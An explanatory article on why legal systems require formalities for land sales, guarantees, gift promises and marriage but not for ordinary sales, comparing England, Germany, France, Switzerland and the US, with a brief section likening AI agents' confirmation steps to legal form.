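# Why land, guarantees, marriage and gifts need legal form, and when AI agents should ask for confirmation

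## What is a legal formality, and which transactions need one?

A legal formality, or form requirement, is a rule that a transaction has legal effect only if the parties make it in a prescribed way, such as in writing or before a notary. Most contracts need no particular form, but legal systems in Europe and North America require one for a fairly small group of acts, including transferring land, guaranteeing another person's debt, promising a gift and marrying. Legal scholars have long asked why these acts need a special form and others don't. The question has also become a practical one now that AI systems can buy, send and sign things for their users.

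Suppose a nurse in Leeds buys groceries every week. In March she agrees, over the garden fence, to buy a neighbour's used bicycle for £150. In May she and the owner of a flat shake hands on a price of £210,000. In July she tells a bank by telephone that she will repay her brother's loan if he does not. In September she promises her niece £3,000 towards university, and in December she marries.

Only the sales of the groceries and the bicycle are binding without a formality. Under the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, people can make a contract of sale in writing, by word of mouth, by a mixture of the two, or by conduct, as at a supermarket till where nobody speaks. If the neighbour sells the bicycle to someone else the next day, the nurse can sue for breach of contract.

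A handshake over the sale of a flat does not create a contract. In England and Wales, the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989* requires a contract for the sale of land to be in writing, to contain all the terms the parties have expressly agreed, and to be signed by each side. Until then, either side can normally withdraw. A promise made to a bank by telephone to answer for another person's debt cannot be enforced in court, because the *Statute of Frauds (1677)* still requires the agreement, or at least a note of it, to be in writing and signed by the guarantor or the guarantor's authorised representative.

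The niece cannot sue for her £3,000 either. English courts enforce an informal promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and she has given nothing. American courts take a broadly similar approach. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter from a US contracts textbook, treats consideration as what separates enforceable bargains from unenforceable promises of gifts. The kitchen wedding does not make the couple spouses, however sincerely they mean their vows.

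### The range of forms

In both main Western legal traditions, transactions need no particular form by default. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), Lord Sumption noted that the common law has no formal requirements for a simple contract and that the remaining exceptions all come from statutes. German private law has the same default. The University of Göttingen's *Kurzvortrag aus dem Bürgerlichen Recht*, an outline answer for a law examination, derives it from people's freedom to arrange their own affairs. The exceptions vary widely in how much effort they require.

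Speech and conduct are the lightest forms, followed by unsigned text, such as an email or a phone message, and then signed writing. Legal systems disagree about what counts as a signature. The law firm Glovers, in its note on *Golden Ocean Group Ltd v Salgaocar Mining Industries PVT Ltd* (2012), describes a guarantee that two companies negotiated by email over four weeks. Nobody signed a final document, but the English Court of Appeal held that the emails satisfied the 1677 statute. In 1990, the appeal court in Frankfurt held that a guarantee sent by fax was invalid. According to the DGUV's digest of the judgment, *Keine wirksame Bürgschaftsverpflichtung durch Telefax*, the court reasoned that a fax is a remote copy of a paper that stays with the sender, so it does not carry the guarantor's own signature.

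A form requirement may apply to only one side of a contract. In *Lösungsskizze zum Übungsfall 1*, a University of Cologne teaching case by Scholl and Reiss, a guarantor promises €380,000 by letter and the creditor accepts by telephone. The contract is valid because German law requires only the guarantor, who takes on the risk, to make the commitment in writing.

Some rules also require the signer to write a key term personally. In Switzerland, an individual who guarantees a debt of up to 2,000 francs must handwrite the amount in the document. France requires a private guarantor to add a personal statement of the promise, with the maximum sum in both words and figures. Since 2022, this statement no longer has to be handwritten.

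An English deed also requires a witness. Under the 1989 Act, a deed must make clear on its face that its maker intends it to be one. The maker must sign it in the presence of a witness, who attests the signature, and must then deliver it, which means showing by words or conduct an intention to be bound by it. Individuals also needed a seal, which by the twentieth century was often a small circle of red adhesive paper, until the 1989 Act abolished the requirement.

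A notarial act involves a public legal officer. In continental Europe, the notary draws up the document, reads it aloud and explains to the parties what they are committing themselves to. An American notary public does much less, mostly checking identity and watching someone sign. The strictest formality is personal appearance before an official after a waiting period, which in practice applies only to marriage. With rare exceptions, nobody can marry by post or through a stand-in.

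Whether a transaction needs a particular form can depend on who makes it and in what circumstances, as well as on its type. German merchants can give a guarantee in the course of business without putting it in writing. According to the Göttingen outline, the reasoning is that people with business experience do not need the protection. In England, a sale of land at a public auction is exempt from the rule that land sales need signed writing.

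People can also impose a formality on themselves by contract. In *Rock Advertising*, the landlord, MWB, let serviced offices in London under an agreement that could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. By February 2012 the tenant was more than £12,000 behind. Its director discussed a new payment schedule by telephone with an MWB credit controller. He said she had agreed to it, but she denied it. The trial judge believed him, but the tenant still lost because the Supreme Court held that the clause made the oral change invalid. Lord Sumption saw no reason in principle why parties should not agree to the kind of rule that statutes already apply to land.

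### What happens when the form is missing

The harshest consequence is that the transaction is void, meaning it never legally existed. This is the default in Germany, where section 125 of the Civil Code makes a transaction void if it lacks a form required by statute, so the guarantor who sent the fax in the Frankfurt case was not bound.

In English law, an unwritten guarantee can be a contract, but it is unenforceable, so no court will compel the guarantor to pay. The leading case is *Actionstrength Limited v International Glass Engineering In Gl En SpA and others*, decided in 2003 by the House of Lords, then the highest UK court. Actionstrength supplied workers to build a glass factory in Yorkshire for Saint-Gobain. The main contractor did not pay, and then became insolvent. Estates Gazette's *Law lords dismiss Yorkshire development dispute* reports that Actionstrength's award against the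 contractor was around £1.3 million. Actionstrength then sought payment from Saint-Gobain, alleging that it had orally promised to make sure Actionstrength was paid. The claim failed without a trial of whether the promise had been made. Lord Hoffmann explained that the statute exists so that courts need not decide who is telling the truth about an oral guarantee.

Estates Gazette's *Contracts for the sale of land* explains that before the 1989 Act, an oral contract for land was valid in English law but the courts would not enforce it. LexisNexis' *Residential contracts* states that a land contract that does not meet the statutory requirements is now void. A guarantor who pays on an unenforceable promise has paid under a valid contract, so will normally not get the money back. A guarantor can also make an earlier oral promise enforceable by confirming it in a signed letter, because a signed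 note of the agreement satisfies the 1677 statute. A void land contract cannot be confirmed in this way, so the buyer and seller must make a new one.

The mildest consequence is a transaction that is valid but hard to prove. The nurse's bicycle is an example, since she has only her word against her neighbour's. Under French law, a private sale for more than €1,500 is valid without writing, but if one side denies it, a court will in principle accept only written proof.

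Courts occasionally uphold a transaction that lacks the required form. The Göttingen outline describes a case in which a creditor relied on a debtor's word as a nobleman and both knowingly skipped the required form. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, treated the transaction as void. Its successor, the Federal Court of Justice, once upheld a formally defective land contract between a housing company and a couple who had trusted the company's mistaken belief that no form was necessary, but its later decisions are stricter. Deliberate deception about the need for form is the clearest ground for an exception. In England, Actionstrength argued that Saint-Gobain had encouraged it to keep its workers on site and so could not rely on the statute. The House of Lords held that a claimant must show something beyond the promise itself, because otherwise the requirement of writing would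 have almost no effect.

### Five transactions in five legal systems

The main requirements for private individuals are as follows. The last column gives the common American pattern, from which individual states depart.

| Transaction | England | Germany | France | Switzerland | Typical US state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of goods | None | None | None; written proof above €1,500 | None | Signed writing from $500 |
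| Land | Signed writing for the contract; deed and registration for the transfer | Notarial act and registration | Notarial act, as a condition of registration | Notarial act and registration | Signed writing for the contract; signed deed for the transfer |
| Guarantee | Signed writing or signed note | Signed writing | Guarantor's own statement of the amount in words and figures | Notarial act; handwritten amount up to 2,000 francs | Signed writing |
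| Promise of a gift | Deed | Notarial act | Notarial act | Signed writing; notarial act for land | Usually unenforceable in any form |
| Marriage | Notice or banns, then a ceremony with two witnesses | Both partners in person before a registrar | Published notice, then both partners in person before a registrar | Preliminary procedure, then both partners in person before a registrar | Licence, then usually a ceremony |

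The legal systems agree most closely on goods and marriage, and least on gifts. In Switzerland, a signature is enough to make a promise of a gift binding. The same promise needs a notary in Germany or France, and an American may have no dependable way to make it binding. Americans traditionally used a seal, but it has lost some or all of its effect in many states, as Amiranashvili notes in *Some Characteristics of Formal Requirements for a Legal Transaction in American Law*.

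The American rule for goods is stricter than anything in the European columns. It comes from the English statute of 1677, and every US state has enacted some version of that statute, usually covering guarantees and land as well. Parliament has since repealed nearly all of the original. The rule on guarantees is the only operative rule left in it, and the House of Lords applied that rule against Actionstrength in 2003, so Amiranashvili is mistaken in dating its end to 1954.

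### What form does

The usual terms for the purposes of legal form come from two American articles of 1941, one by Lon Fuller on contracts and the other by Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson on wills. *Formalizing Gratuitous And Contractual Transfers* (Hirsch, 2014) compares the two articles, neither of which cites the other. In both, form serves as proof, because a document shows that a transaction took place and on what terms. Form also separates legally binding acts from casual talk; Gulliver and Tilson called this the ritual function and Fuller the channelling function. Fuller added a cautionary function, which is to make people stop and think before they bind themselves. Gulliver and Tilson added a protective function, since witnesses make it harder to pressure someone, especially a dying person, into signing.

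### AI agents and confirmation steps

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as buying, sending, signing or deleting. At a confirmation step, the agent stops and proceeds only if its user approves the specific action. The comparison with legal form arises because software can now complete in seconds transactions that the law slows down. Between routine tasks, an agent with access to its user's mailbox could send the kind of email that the Court of Appeal accepted as a signed guarantee in *Golden Ocean*, though whether it would bind the user depends on the agent's authority. A user who tells an agent never to spend more than £100 without asking has created a private form requirement, rather like the clause in MWB's contract.

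Someone has to choose which actions deserve such a pause, and lawmakers have made similar choices for centuries. Four features seem to recur in the acts they picked: the act is hard to undo, a lot is at stake, people do it rarely, and one side gives or risks something without getting anything back. These features are an inference from the rules, not a test stated in any code, and can be checked against the rule for each transaction.

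## Why can ordinary sales be made without any form?

Everyday sales have few of the four features. A week's groceries cost the nurse little compared with her salary, she buys them often, and she and the shop each get something in return. If the four features help to explain why land and marriage need a form, their absence should help to explain why everyday sales don't.

By default, contracts need no particular form, a rule lawyers call freedom of form. The law firm Fondia's guide *Freedom of Form and Formalities in General* explains that a spoken contract in Finland normally has the same force as a written one.

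Article 11 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG, 1980) states the rule most clearly. The treaty mainly covers sales between businesses in different countries. Under Article 11, the parties need no writing to make or prove a contract of sale. A party may prove a sale "by any means, including witnesses", according to the text reproduced in the digest of court decisions from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. French law, by contrast, requires written proof of larger private sales.

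Article 11 also overrides national rules that require a signature, according to *Writing Requirements*, a commentary on the convention. An American manufacturer can therefore make a binding contract by telephone for $50,000 of machine parts from a German supplier, although the same order from a supplier in the next state would normally need a signed written record. UNCITRAL explains that Article 96 lets a country that requires sales contracts to be in writing declare that Article 11 does not apply where one of the parties has its place of business there.

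### Fuller's natural formality

Fuller's article, *Consideration and Form*, gives two reasons for not requiring a form for most transactions. The first is that forms "must be reserved for relatively important transactions", as Fuller wrote in a passage that Hirsch quotes. The second is that the situation itself can supply the care and proof that a form would add, which Fuller called natural formality. The law can require less when the situation already supplies more of that care and proof.

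*From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (Kennedy, 2000), a history of the ideas behind Fuller's article, singles out this second argument as striking. Fuller asked whether a type of situation already serves the evidentiary, cautionary and channelling functions of form. If it does, requiring a form as well adds trouble and little benefit.

A sale usually does well on these tests. When the nurse buys her neighbour's bicycle, the neighbour asks £180, she offers £130, and they settle on £150. Bargaining makes each of them think about what the bicycle is worth and whether to walk away. Nobody haggles at a supermarket till, but the nurse knows roughly what milk should cost, and if she buys a bad brand this week she can avoid it next week.

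Ordinary sales also usually leave enough proof without a form. Once the bicycle is in her shed and the money is in her neighbour's account, neither of them has much reason to deny the sale. A shop gives a receipt, and a card payment leaves a bank record. Handing over the goods also shows that the negotiation is over. If the two only agree that she will collect the bicycle and pay next Saturday, their word may be the only evidence until then.

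Being able to undo a sale also reduces the loss from a mistake, though it doesn't prove anything and may even make a buyer less careful. A British consumer who orders a coat online can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving it. If the nurse regrets buying the bicycle and resells it for £120, she loses £30 and the afternoon she spent selling it.

Not every sale has all of these supports. Habit makes a buyer more competent but can make any one purchase harder to remember. Hirsch cites psychological research showing that memories of similar events interfere with one another, so a trader who makes hundreds of deals may struggle to recall a particular one. Buying online removes the haggling and the handover but leaves a better record than buying at most market stalls.

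There is also an economic explanation, which Baron (1989) describes and questions in *Gifts, Bargains, and Form*. On the usual view, bargains create wealth and so deserve enforcement without formalities, whereas gifts only transfer existing wealth. Baron objects that the law then oddly treats people as trustworthy when they trade with strangers for their own benefit, but as suspect when they give to their families. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks traders are especially honest. But natural formality doesn't depend on honesty, because a receipt is evidence even if the person holding it is a liar.

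### What a form would cost

Suppose every purchase needed a short signed document that took five minutes to complete. Someone who makes 20 purchases a week would spend 100 minutes a week on paperwork, or about 87 hours a year, which is more than two full working weeks. A formality that applied only to buying a home could take ten hours and still average only one hour a year for someone who buys a home once a decade.

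The benefits differ even more. Suppose, for illustration, that one informal purchase in 100 ends with the buyer losing the whole price, that a document would always prevent this, and that the buyer's time is worth £12 an hour. On a £30 purchase, the document saves an average of 30p and costs £1 in time. On the £210,000 flat, it saves an average of £2,100. Real disputes are messier, but the gap is large enough that the exact figures hardly matter. A form is more worthwhile when purchases are large and rare, because a higher price raises what it can save and less frequent use lowers its yearly cost.

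Besides taking time, every form requirement defeats some genuine agreements because people forget it, misunderstand it or never knew about it. Hirsch quotes Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, who thought that the witness rules for wills of land had overturned many honest wills and prevented far fewer forged ones. If a similar rule applied to buying groceries, people would break it every day.

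### How sales lost their formality

English law once required a form for larger sales. Under the *Statute of Frauds (1677)*, a buyer or seller who wanted to enforce a sale of goods priced at £10 or more generally needed a note signed by the other side. The extract in GCCCD's open textbook *Statute of Frauds* shows that no note was needed if the buyer paid part of the price, gave something "in earnest" (a token payment to seal the bargain), or accepted and received some of the goods. Parliament had in effect allowed for what Fuller, almost three centuries later, called natural formality.

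The rule made more sense in the courts of the time. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Repeal of the Contracts Enforcement Act 1956* (1997), a review of the statute's remaining rules, explains that the parties to a contract could not testify in a case about it. Jurors could rely on their local knowledge, and some of their verdicts were startling. In 1671 Sir Matthew Hale, the Chief Justice of the King's Bench, complained that two men could not talk without some fellow in a corner swearing he had heard a promise. Hale wanted a ceremony, such as striking hands, for every binding promise.

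A wool merchant sued by a stranger over an invented sale therefore could not testify that it never happened, even if a bribed bystander swore that it had. Open Casebook's *More About Formalism* describes the law of the period as arguably too favourable to claimants, when people were very ready to sue. Requiring a signed note gave the merchant a defence that did not depend on anyone's testimony.

By the second half of the nineteenth century, English courts allowed the parties to give evidence, which removed the main reason for the rule. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge and legal writer, observed in 1885 that the goods rule usually did no more than let a man break his promise with impunity. The New Zealand Law Commission quotes the remark with approval. Parliament repealed the rule for goods in 1954, when £10 was roughly a week's pay for a manual worker. It kept the writing rules for land and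 for guarantees, the latter because reformers feared that inexperienced people would take on debts they did not understand. New Zealand did the same in 1956.

The United States kept the rule for goods in section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that almost every state has adopted. *A Neo Institutional Paradigm for Contracts formed in Cyberspace* calls the rule perhaps the most debated and criticised regulatory device in contract law. If a sale is for $500 or more, a court will enforce the contract only against a party who signed some writing that shows a sale took place. The writing can omit terms or get them wrong, but the court will not enforce the contract beyond the quantity of goods the writing shows.

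The exceptions are broad. No signed writing is necessary for goods that the buyer has received and accepted, for goods that the seller has accepted payment for, or for a contract that the resisting party admits in court. If a buyer orally orders custom goods that are unsuitable for ordinary resale, such as curtains cut for oddly shaped windows, the seller can enforce the order after making a substantial start on them. Between merchants, one side's written confirmation can bind the other if the recipient has reason to know its contents and does not object in writing within ten days. In most of these cases, something other than the resisting party's signature indicates that there was a deal.

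Reformers have tried to go further. Hirsch recounts that a 1990 draft revision of the UCC would have dropped the writing rule for goods, but later drafts restored it. The version proposed in 2003 would have raised the threshold from $500 to $5,000, but the Uniform Law Commission withdrew it in 2011. The $500 figure dates from the early 1950s, when it bought about as much as $6,000 does now. Inflation alone has extended a rule for substantial purchases to many telephones and sofas.

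American law does not consistently require more form for more valuable sales. The UCC requires no writing for a sale of shares or other securities, whatever the price. A spoken agreement to sell $6 million of shares can therefore be enforceable when a spoken agreement to sell a $600 sofa is not. Some of these differences reflect legal history and the practices of particular markets more than how much anyone stands to lose.

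### Form by situation instead of label

The form required for a transfer of property now depends mainly on whether the law treats it as a contract, a gift or a will. Hirsch thinks the form should depend instead on the circumstances: how long will pass before the transfer takes effect, how complicated the terms are, whether someone is vulnerable to pressure, and whether both parties will be available to testify if a dispute arises.

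Most sales are what Hirsch calls spot transfers, which take place soon after the decision to make them, between people in good health. If the buyer and seller disagree, both can testify while their memories are fresh, each can cross-examine the other, and perjury is a crime. Hirsch doubts the value of requiring a written document for such deals, even when the sums are large. Complicated terms are a better reason for a document, since honest people can remember them differently, but businesses generally know this and write them down without being required to.

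Form matters more when a transfer takes effect years later. Someone may make a will at 40 and die at 85, and by the time it takes effect, the one person who knew what it was supposed to mean can't testify. Writing preserves the terms, and witnesses help to show that the document is genuine and more than a draft. Hirsch argues that contracts with the same time lag need the same safeguards. One example is a 1915 California case about an agreement to give a man a home for life in return for $7,000 when he died. When Hirsch was writing in 2014, people in 23 states could still make a binding oral contract to leave property by will. The American rule that a contract must be in writing if it cannot be performed within a year does not cover these agreements, because the person might die within the year.

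Transfers by a dying person need different safeguards. The terms will still be fresh in everyone's mind when a dispute begins, and approaching death makes the occasion solemn enough. But the person will not be there to testify, and illness makes people easier to pressure. Hirsch would therefore accept a spoken declaration if there were witnesses, and would apply the same reasoning to deathbed gifts.

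Situational rules would make it harder for people to know in advance which form to use, because it is easier to tell whether a document is a will than whether its maker is "near death". Hirsch accepts that such rules would be less clear-cut, but replies that courts have already worked out much of what "near death" means, and that anyone in doubt can use the stricter form. The second reply works well for people with lawyers, but less well for people who don't realize there is any doubt.

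The theory is also a proposal for reform, so it may not explain why today's rules exist. Hirsch finds that American law has been moving away from situational exceptions. The theory also fits the four features only partly, because it gives weight to time, complexity, vulnerability and lost testimony, but very little to how much is at stake or how hard the transfer is to reverse. Hirsch sees no good reason to require more form for a contract to sell land than for a contract to sell goods, though nearly every legal system makes that distinction.

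### Could the parties choose their own form?

Eric Posner, an American law professor, has asked why the law should require any form at all. In a 1996 article that Hirsch discusses, Posner accepts that a document can provide proof and show that a deal is final. But the people making the deal get those benefits and bear the expense and effort of preparing the document, so they can decide whether it is worthwhile. They can write everything down, or say aloud that they want the agreement to be legally binding. The clause in MWB's office agreement requiring changes to be signed is an example of parties choosing a form for themselves.

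Posner makes one exception, for invented agreements. A person who never made a deal had no chance to choose how to record it, and needs protection from someone who claims they did. Posner thinks the best compulsory form is easy for a genuine promisor to use and hard for a fraudster to imitate. A signature meets that standard fairly well, but a spoken formula meets it badly because anyone can claim to have heard it.

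Hirsch agrees that experienced businesses can look after themselves, but would still keep some compulsory forms, partly because many people don't know what a form costs or what it protects them from, so they can't choose sensibly. This applies especially to people making wills and gifts, who may have no commercial experience.

The other is about knowing when words are final. Suppose two people are discussing the sale of a house, and one says, "That's settled, then." This could be a commitment or just a hopeful summary. Adding "and I mean that to be final" only helps if both people understand that these words, unlike the earlier ones, have legal effect. Hirsch argues that this leads to an infinite regress, which a recognised form such as a signature can stop. The argument is a little too strong, because people make themselves understood without special forms all the time, and a court can ask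 what a reasonable listener would have taken the words to mean. It is stronger when the parties have no shared custom.

Hirsch accepts that custom can show when a deal has been made if people make that kind of deal often, and gives the handshake as an example. The two scholars therefore largely agree about everyday sales. The nurse has been through a supermarket checkout thousands of times and knows exactly when she has bought something. She may buy only two or three homes in her life, so she has far less practice at telling when discussing a home has turned into buying it.

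## Why does land change hands only by deed, notary or registration?

When someone buys a home, the law fixes when the buyer and seller are committed. England and Germany both use three steps: a contract in a prescribed form, a formal transfer, and an entry in a public register. Either side can normally withdraw before the contract is made, and the buyer becomes the full legal owner only when the register entry is made.

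### A sale in England

After the nurse shakes hands on the £210,000 flat, neither she nor the owner is bound for some weeks. Her conveyancer, a lawyer who handles property transfers, checks who owns the flat and what rights other people have over it. If a surveyor finds damp, she can pull out. The owner can also sell to someone who offers £220,000, which the English call gazumping.

The two conveyancers then settle the contract. Under the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989*, the contract can state the agreed terms or refer to another document that contains them. Each side can also sign a separate copy, as long as every copy contains all the terms. Almost everyone does this because, as LexisNexis explains, a single document takes effect when the last person signs it, which makes the timing hard to control. With two copies, each side can sign in advance, and nobody is bound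 until the conveyancers exchange them, usually by telephone under a procedure drawn up by the Law Society.

That exchange binds both sides. The nurse normally pays a deposit of 10%, or £21,000, which she could lose if she backs out.

The seller still owns the flat. On the agreed completion date, the nurse's conveyancer sends the rest of the money and the seller hands over a deed. Under the *Law of Property Act 1925*, a conveyance can transfer legal ownership only if it is a deed, so a signed letter saying "the flat is now yours" would not be enough.

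The nurse's conveyancer then applies to HM Land Registry. Under the Land Registration Act 2002, she becomes the legal owner only when the registry enters her name, and by then she may have been living in the flat for weeks. To protect her until then, her conveyancer will have made an official search before completion, which gives her application priority over competing ones for 30 working days.

### The same sale in Germany

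Suppose a nurse in Leipzig agrees by handshake to buy a similar flat from a housing company for €250,000. This agreement has no legal effect either, and German law also blocks some ways around the rule. According to the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Conditions and procedure for the acquisition of real estate*, a reservation agreement with an estate agent can need a notary too, because it may indirectly pressure the buyer into the purchase.

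One notary acts for both the buyer and the seller and must be impartial. The notary discusses the terms with them, consults the land register, points out risks and drafts the contract. At the appointment, the notary identifies the buyer and seller, checks that they have legal capacity, and reads the whole contract aloud. The buyer and seller cannot waive the reading, even if both have already studied the contract. The notary must also explain the terms and their consequences, and the parties can still make changes. The buyer and seller then sign, followed by the notary.

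Both sides usually become bound at the end of this appointment. They can also commit at different times, because the law allows separate notarial acts for the offer and the acceptance. The side making the offer is bound once a certified copy reaches the other side, normally for about four weeks if the offer sets no deadline. The other side is not bound until a notary records the acceptance. Splitting the contract this way could leave a consumer with less advice, so the Ministry of Justice says that it needs a good reason, and that the side in greater need of protection should make the offer and receive the full explanation.

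The contract obliges the housing company to transfer the flat but does not transfer it. The transfer also requires both sides to declare before a notary, in each other's presence, that ownership is to pass (section 925 of the Civil Code, translated in *Title 2. Acquisition and loss of ownership of plots of land*). They usually do this at the same appointment, in person or through a representative.

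The declaration cannot be conditional, so the seller cannot add "if the buyer pays". To protect the seller, notaries hold back the application to the land register until the price has arrived. Meanwhile, a provisional entry in the register protects the buyer against a second sale. The nurse becomes the owner when the land registry enters her name.

### Two weeks to read the draft

Under section 17(2a) of the Beurkundungsgesetz, the German act on notarial procedure, a consumer who buys land from a business or sells land to one should normally receive the draft contract two weeks before the appointment. The nurse can use the time to find out how the purchase would affect her taxes, send a builder to look at the roof, and decide whether the flat is worth the price. The notary does none of this for her. If she were buying from another private individual, the two-week rule would not apply.

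The University of Münster report *Verbraucherschutz durch Notarinnen und Notare* explains that the buyer must get the draft contract from the notary who will record it or from a partner in the same practice. A copy from the seller's sales staff isn't enough. This puts the buyer in contact with someone neutral before the appointment, when it is still easy to ask questions.

The two-week period is the norm, but exceptions are allowed. A notary who goes ahead sooner should record the reasons in the document. A breach does not make the contract void, but the notary can face discipline and claims for damages. In *III ZR 292/14*, a case about an appointment in October 2006, the lower court had rejected a claim because the claimant gave no reasons for saying that he would not have signed later. The Federal Court of Justice held that this judgment could not stand. In another case, a notary faced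 disciplinary charges of deliberately breaking the rule in 78 purchases of flats from one group of companies in 2014 and 2015. The rule is evidently easy to evade when a notary and a regular seller both want quick signatures.

A German land buyer gets 14 days to reconsider before she signs, while someone who buys a coat online gets them after delivery. The timing makes sense because a shop can resell a returned coat, but undoing a registered sale may involve a bank that has already lent money against the property.

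### Who the rules protect

The Ministry of Justice says a notary is required to prevent rash contracts, inform the parties, provide clear proof of what they agreed, and spare the courts some disputes. Having to appoint a notary also shows people that the transaction is not an everyday one. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, adds that a notary makes sure the words in the document match what the parties intend. The English rule has a narrower aim. According to Estates Gazette, Parliament wanted to stop people making land contracts by accident.

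These reasons concern the buyer and the seller, and they are strong for a home because it costs a nurse several years' pay. If she regrets the purchase, she can resell, but she will not get back the transfer tax, which in Germany is 3.5% to 6.5% of the price, depending on the state. On the Leipzig flat that is €8,750 to €16,250 before any fees, compared with the £30 the English nurse lost on the bicycle she regretted buying.

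A land sale also has too many terms to remember reliably. The sale of a flat may cover the exact boundary, a parking space, a share of the garden, the fitted kitchen, the service charge and the date for handing over the keys. Two honest people could easily remember several of these differently a year later.

Other reasons concern people outside the sale. Suppose the seller once told a neighbour that she could always cross the yard to reach her garage. Whoever owns the flat in 2060 needs to know whether that was a legal right or only a kindness, and by then the seller and the neighbour may both be dead. A bank that lends £180,000 against the flat needs to know that no other lender has an earlier claim. Later buyers and lenders can check the register instead of relying on the seller's memory or honesty.

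Separating the two groups helps to answer Hirsch's doubt that contracts for land need more form than contracts for goods. The interests of later buyers and lenders are a good reason to require deeds and registration, but a weaker reason to regulate the contract, which mainly affects the two people who make it. Parliament could let the nurse make a binding contract by handshake and still refuse to register her as owner without a deed. The contract rules therefore have to be justified by the need for caution and proof. Hirsch's own view that complicated terms justify a document supports those rules for most home sales.

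German law treats its contract rule similarly. If the parties make the contract without a notary but still complete the transfer and registration, the contract becomes valid from then on, which lawyers call cure by performance. This fits a rule meant to protect the two parties from haste better than one meant to protect later buyers, because by that point both parties have gone through with the deal.

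### Why a short lease needs no deed

A lease is also an interest in land, so English law generally requires a deed for it. Section 54(2) of the *Law of Property Act 1925* makes an exception if the lease meets all of these conditions:

- it lasts no more than three years, even if the tenant has an option to extend it;
- it takes effect "in possession", meaning that the tenant is entitled to the premises straight away;
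- the rent is the best that the landlord could reasonably obtain;
- the landlord takes no "fine", an old word for a lump sum paid up front.

A baker can therefore take a small shop for two years at £900 a month by spoken agreement. The preliminary agreement to grant such a lease needs no writing either, as Estates Gazette points out. Another of its articles, *Is it time to end the formality of short leases?*, says the exception spares many thousands of landlords and tenants the inconvenience of a deed.

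Each condition removes a reason for the deed. The short term limits how long a mistake can last. A market rent means neither side is giving anything away, and the ban on lump sums means the tenant hasn't paid for years of use in advance. Because the tenant can move in at once, anyone thinking of buying the building is likely to see a bakery in it and ask questions. If the baker took the same shop for two years starting next spring, the lease would need a deed, because the baker couldn't move in at once.

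However, the rent is not capped. A company could lease a London office for two years at £500,000 a year without a deed, while a 30-year lease of a garage at £500 a year needs one. Parliament evidently cared more about the length of the lease and the fairness of the exchange than about the amount of money.

Estates Gazette treats *Hutchison v B&DF Ltd* (2008) as a warning to both tenants and landlords about the risks of informal leases. The dispute began when a business tenant decided to relocate. If nobody wrote down how long a lease was to last, it can be hard to say how much notice the tenant must give.

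### What the form costs and saves

Notary and land register fees for a German home are usually 1.5% to 2% of the price, or roughly €3,750 to €5,000 on the Leipzig flat. The buyer pays them unless the contract says otherwise. Most German transfer tax rates are well above this, so abolishing the notary would not make buying a home cheap.

Two studies from 2007 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether buyers get good value. The European Commission paid for *Conveyancing Services Market*, led by a research centre at the University of Bremen. The study found that stricter regulation of conveyancing went with higher legal fees but not better service. The Council of the Notariats of the European Union commissioned *Real Estate Conveyancing in 5 European Union Member States* from Peter Murray of Harvard Law School, who concluded that notarial systems offered more legal security at a cost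 that compared well with the alternatives. Both studies are nearly 20 years old, and neither sponsor was neutral, since the Council represents notaries and the Commission was then pressing governments to loosen their rules on the professions.

Savings are harder to measure than fees, because a dispute that never happens leaves no record. Roughly, if the form costs €4,000 on a €250,000 flat, it pays for itself if it prevents one buyer in about 60 from losing the whole price, or one in six from losing a tenth of it. Those rates of loss are high, but part of the €4,000 pays for drafting and registration that a careful buyer would want anyway, so the compulsory part needs to prevent much less.

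### Honest bargains that fail

The main objection to these rules is that they let people get out of promises they really made. If a seller agrees orally to a sale and then accepts a higher offer, the first buyer has no claim, even if ten people heard the seller's promise.

Under the English rule, even a signed contract can be void if it leaves out a term the parties agreed. In *Oun v Ahmad*, reported in Estates Gazette (2008), the parties had signed a document for the sale of leasehold premises, but it omitted some of what they had agreed. The High Court held that they had no binding contract, even on the terms they had written down. This gives someone who regrets a sale a reason to look for an agreed term that the document left out.

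Courts can limit the damage by correcting a document that fails to record the agreement because of a mistake. The 1989 Act lets them decide when the corrected contract took effect. According to Estates Gazette, the court in *Tootal Clothing Ltd v Guinea Properties Management Ltd* (1992) suggested that the rule applies only to contracts that the parties have not yet completed, so a missing term would not undo a completed sale.

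A claimant who has no contract may be able to rely on proprietary estoppel. A court can grant them rights over land if the owner led them to believe that they had or would get such rights, they reasonably relied on that assurance and suffered a loss as a result, and it would be unconscionable for the owner to go back on the assurance.

In *Thorner v Major* (2009), David Thorner had worked without pay for nearly 30 years on the Somerset farm of his father's cousin, Peter. Peter, a man of few words, never promised him the farm outright. In 1990 he handed David a notice about life insurance policies and said it was for his death duties, which David took to mean that he would inherit. Peter died in 2005 without a valid will. The House of Lords awarded David the farm, holding that an assurance need only be clear enough in context. Lord Neuberger thought the 1989 Act did not bar the claim, because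 David was not trying to enforce a contract.

A year earlier, in *Cobbe v Yeoman's Row Management Ltd* (2008), the same court had ruled against a property developer. Mr Cobbe had reached an oral agreement in principle with the company that owned a block of flats in Knightsbridge. He would obtain planning permission at his own expense, buy the block for £12 million, and share the proceeds if the new homes sold for more than £24 million. After he obtained the permission, the company asked for £20 million up front. The House of Lords thought the company had behaved badly, but gave Mr Cobbe only payment for his work and expenses, because he was experienced in property and knew he had no binding contract.

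Lord Scott went further and suggested that a party cannot use estoppel to enforce an agreement that the 1989 Act makes void. Lawyers still disagree about how broadly that remark applies, partly because the Act expressly exempts constructive trusts, which courts recognise to prevent unfairness and which often overlap with estoppel.

So estoppel answers only part of the objection. It helps people like David Thorner, who gave up years of their lives and had little reason to ask for a document. It does very little for a gazumped buyer who has spent £600 on a survey, because she or her conveyancer knew that either side could still withdraw. The rule that exposes her to this loss also lets her withdraw if the survey finds damp. That seems a reasonable trade for most buyers, though it would be better if less time passed between agreeing a sale and exchanging contracts.

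### Electronic deeds and online notaries in 2026

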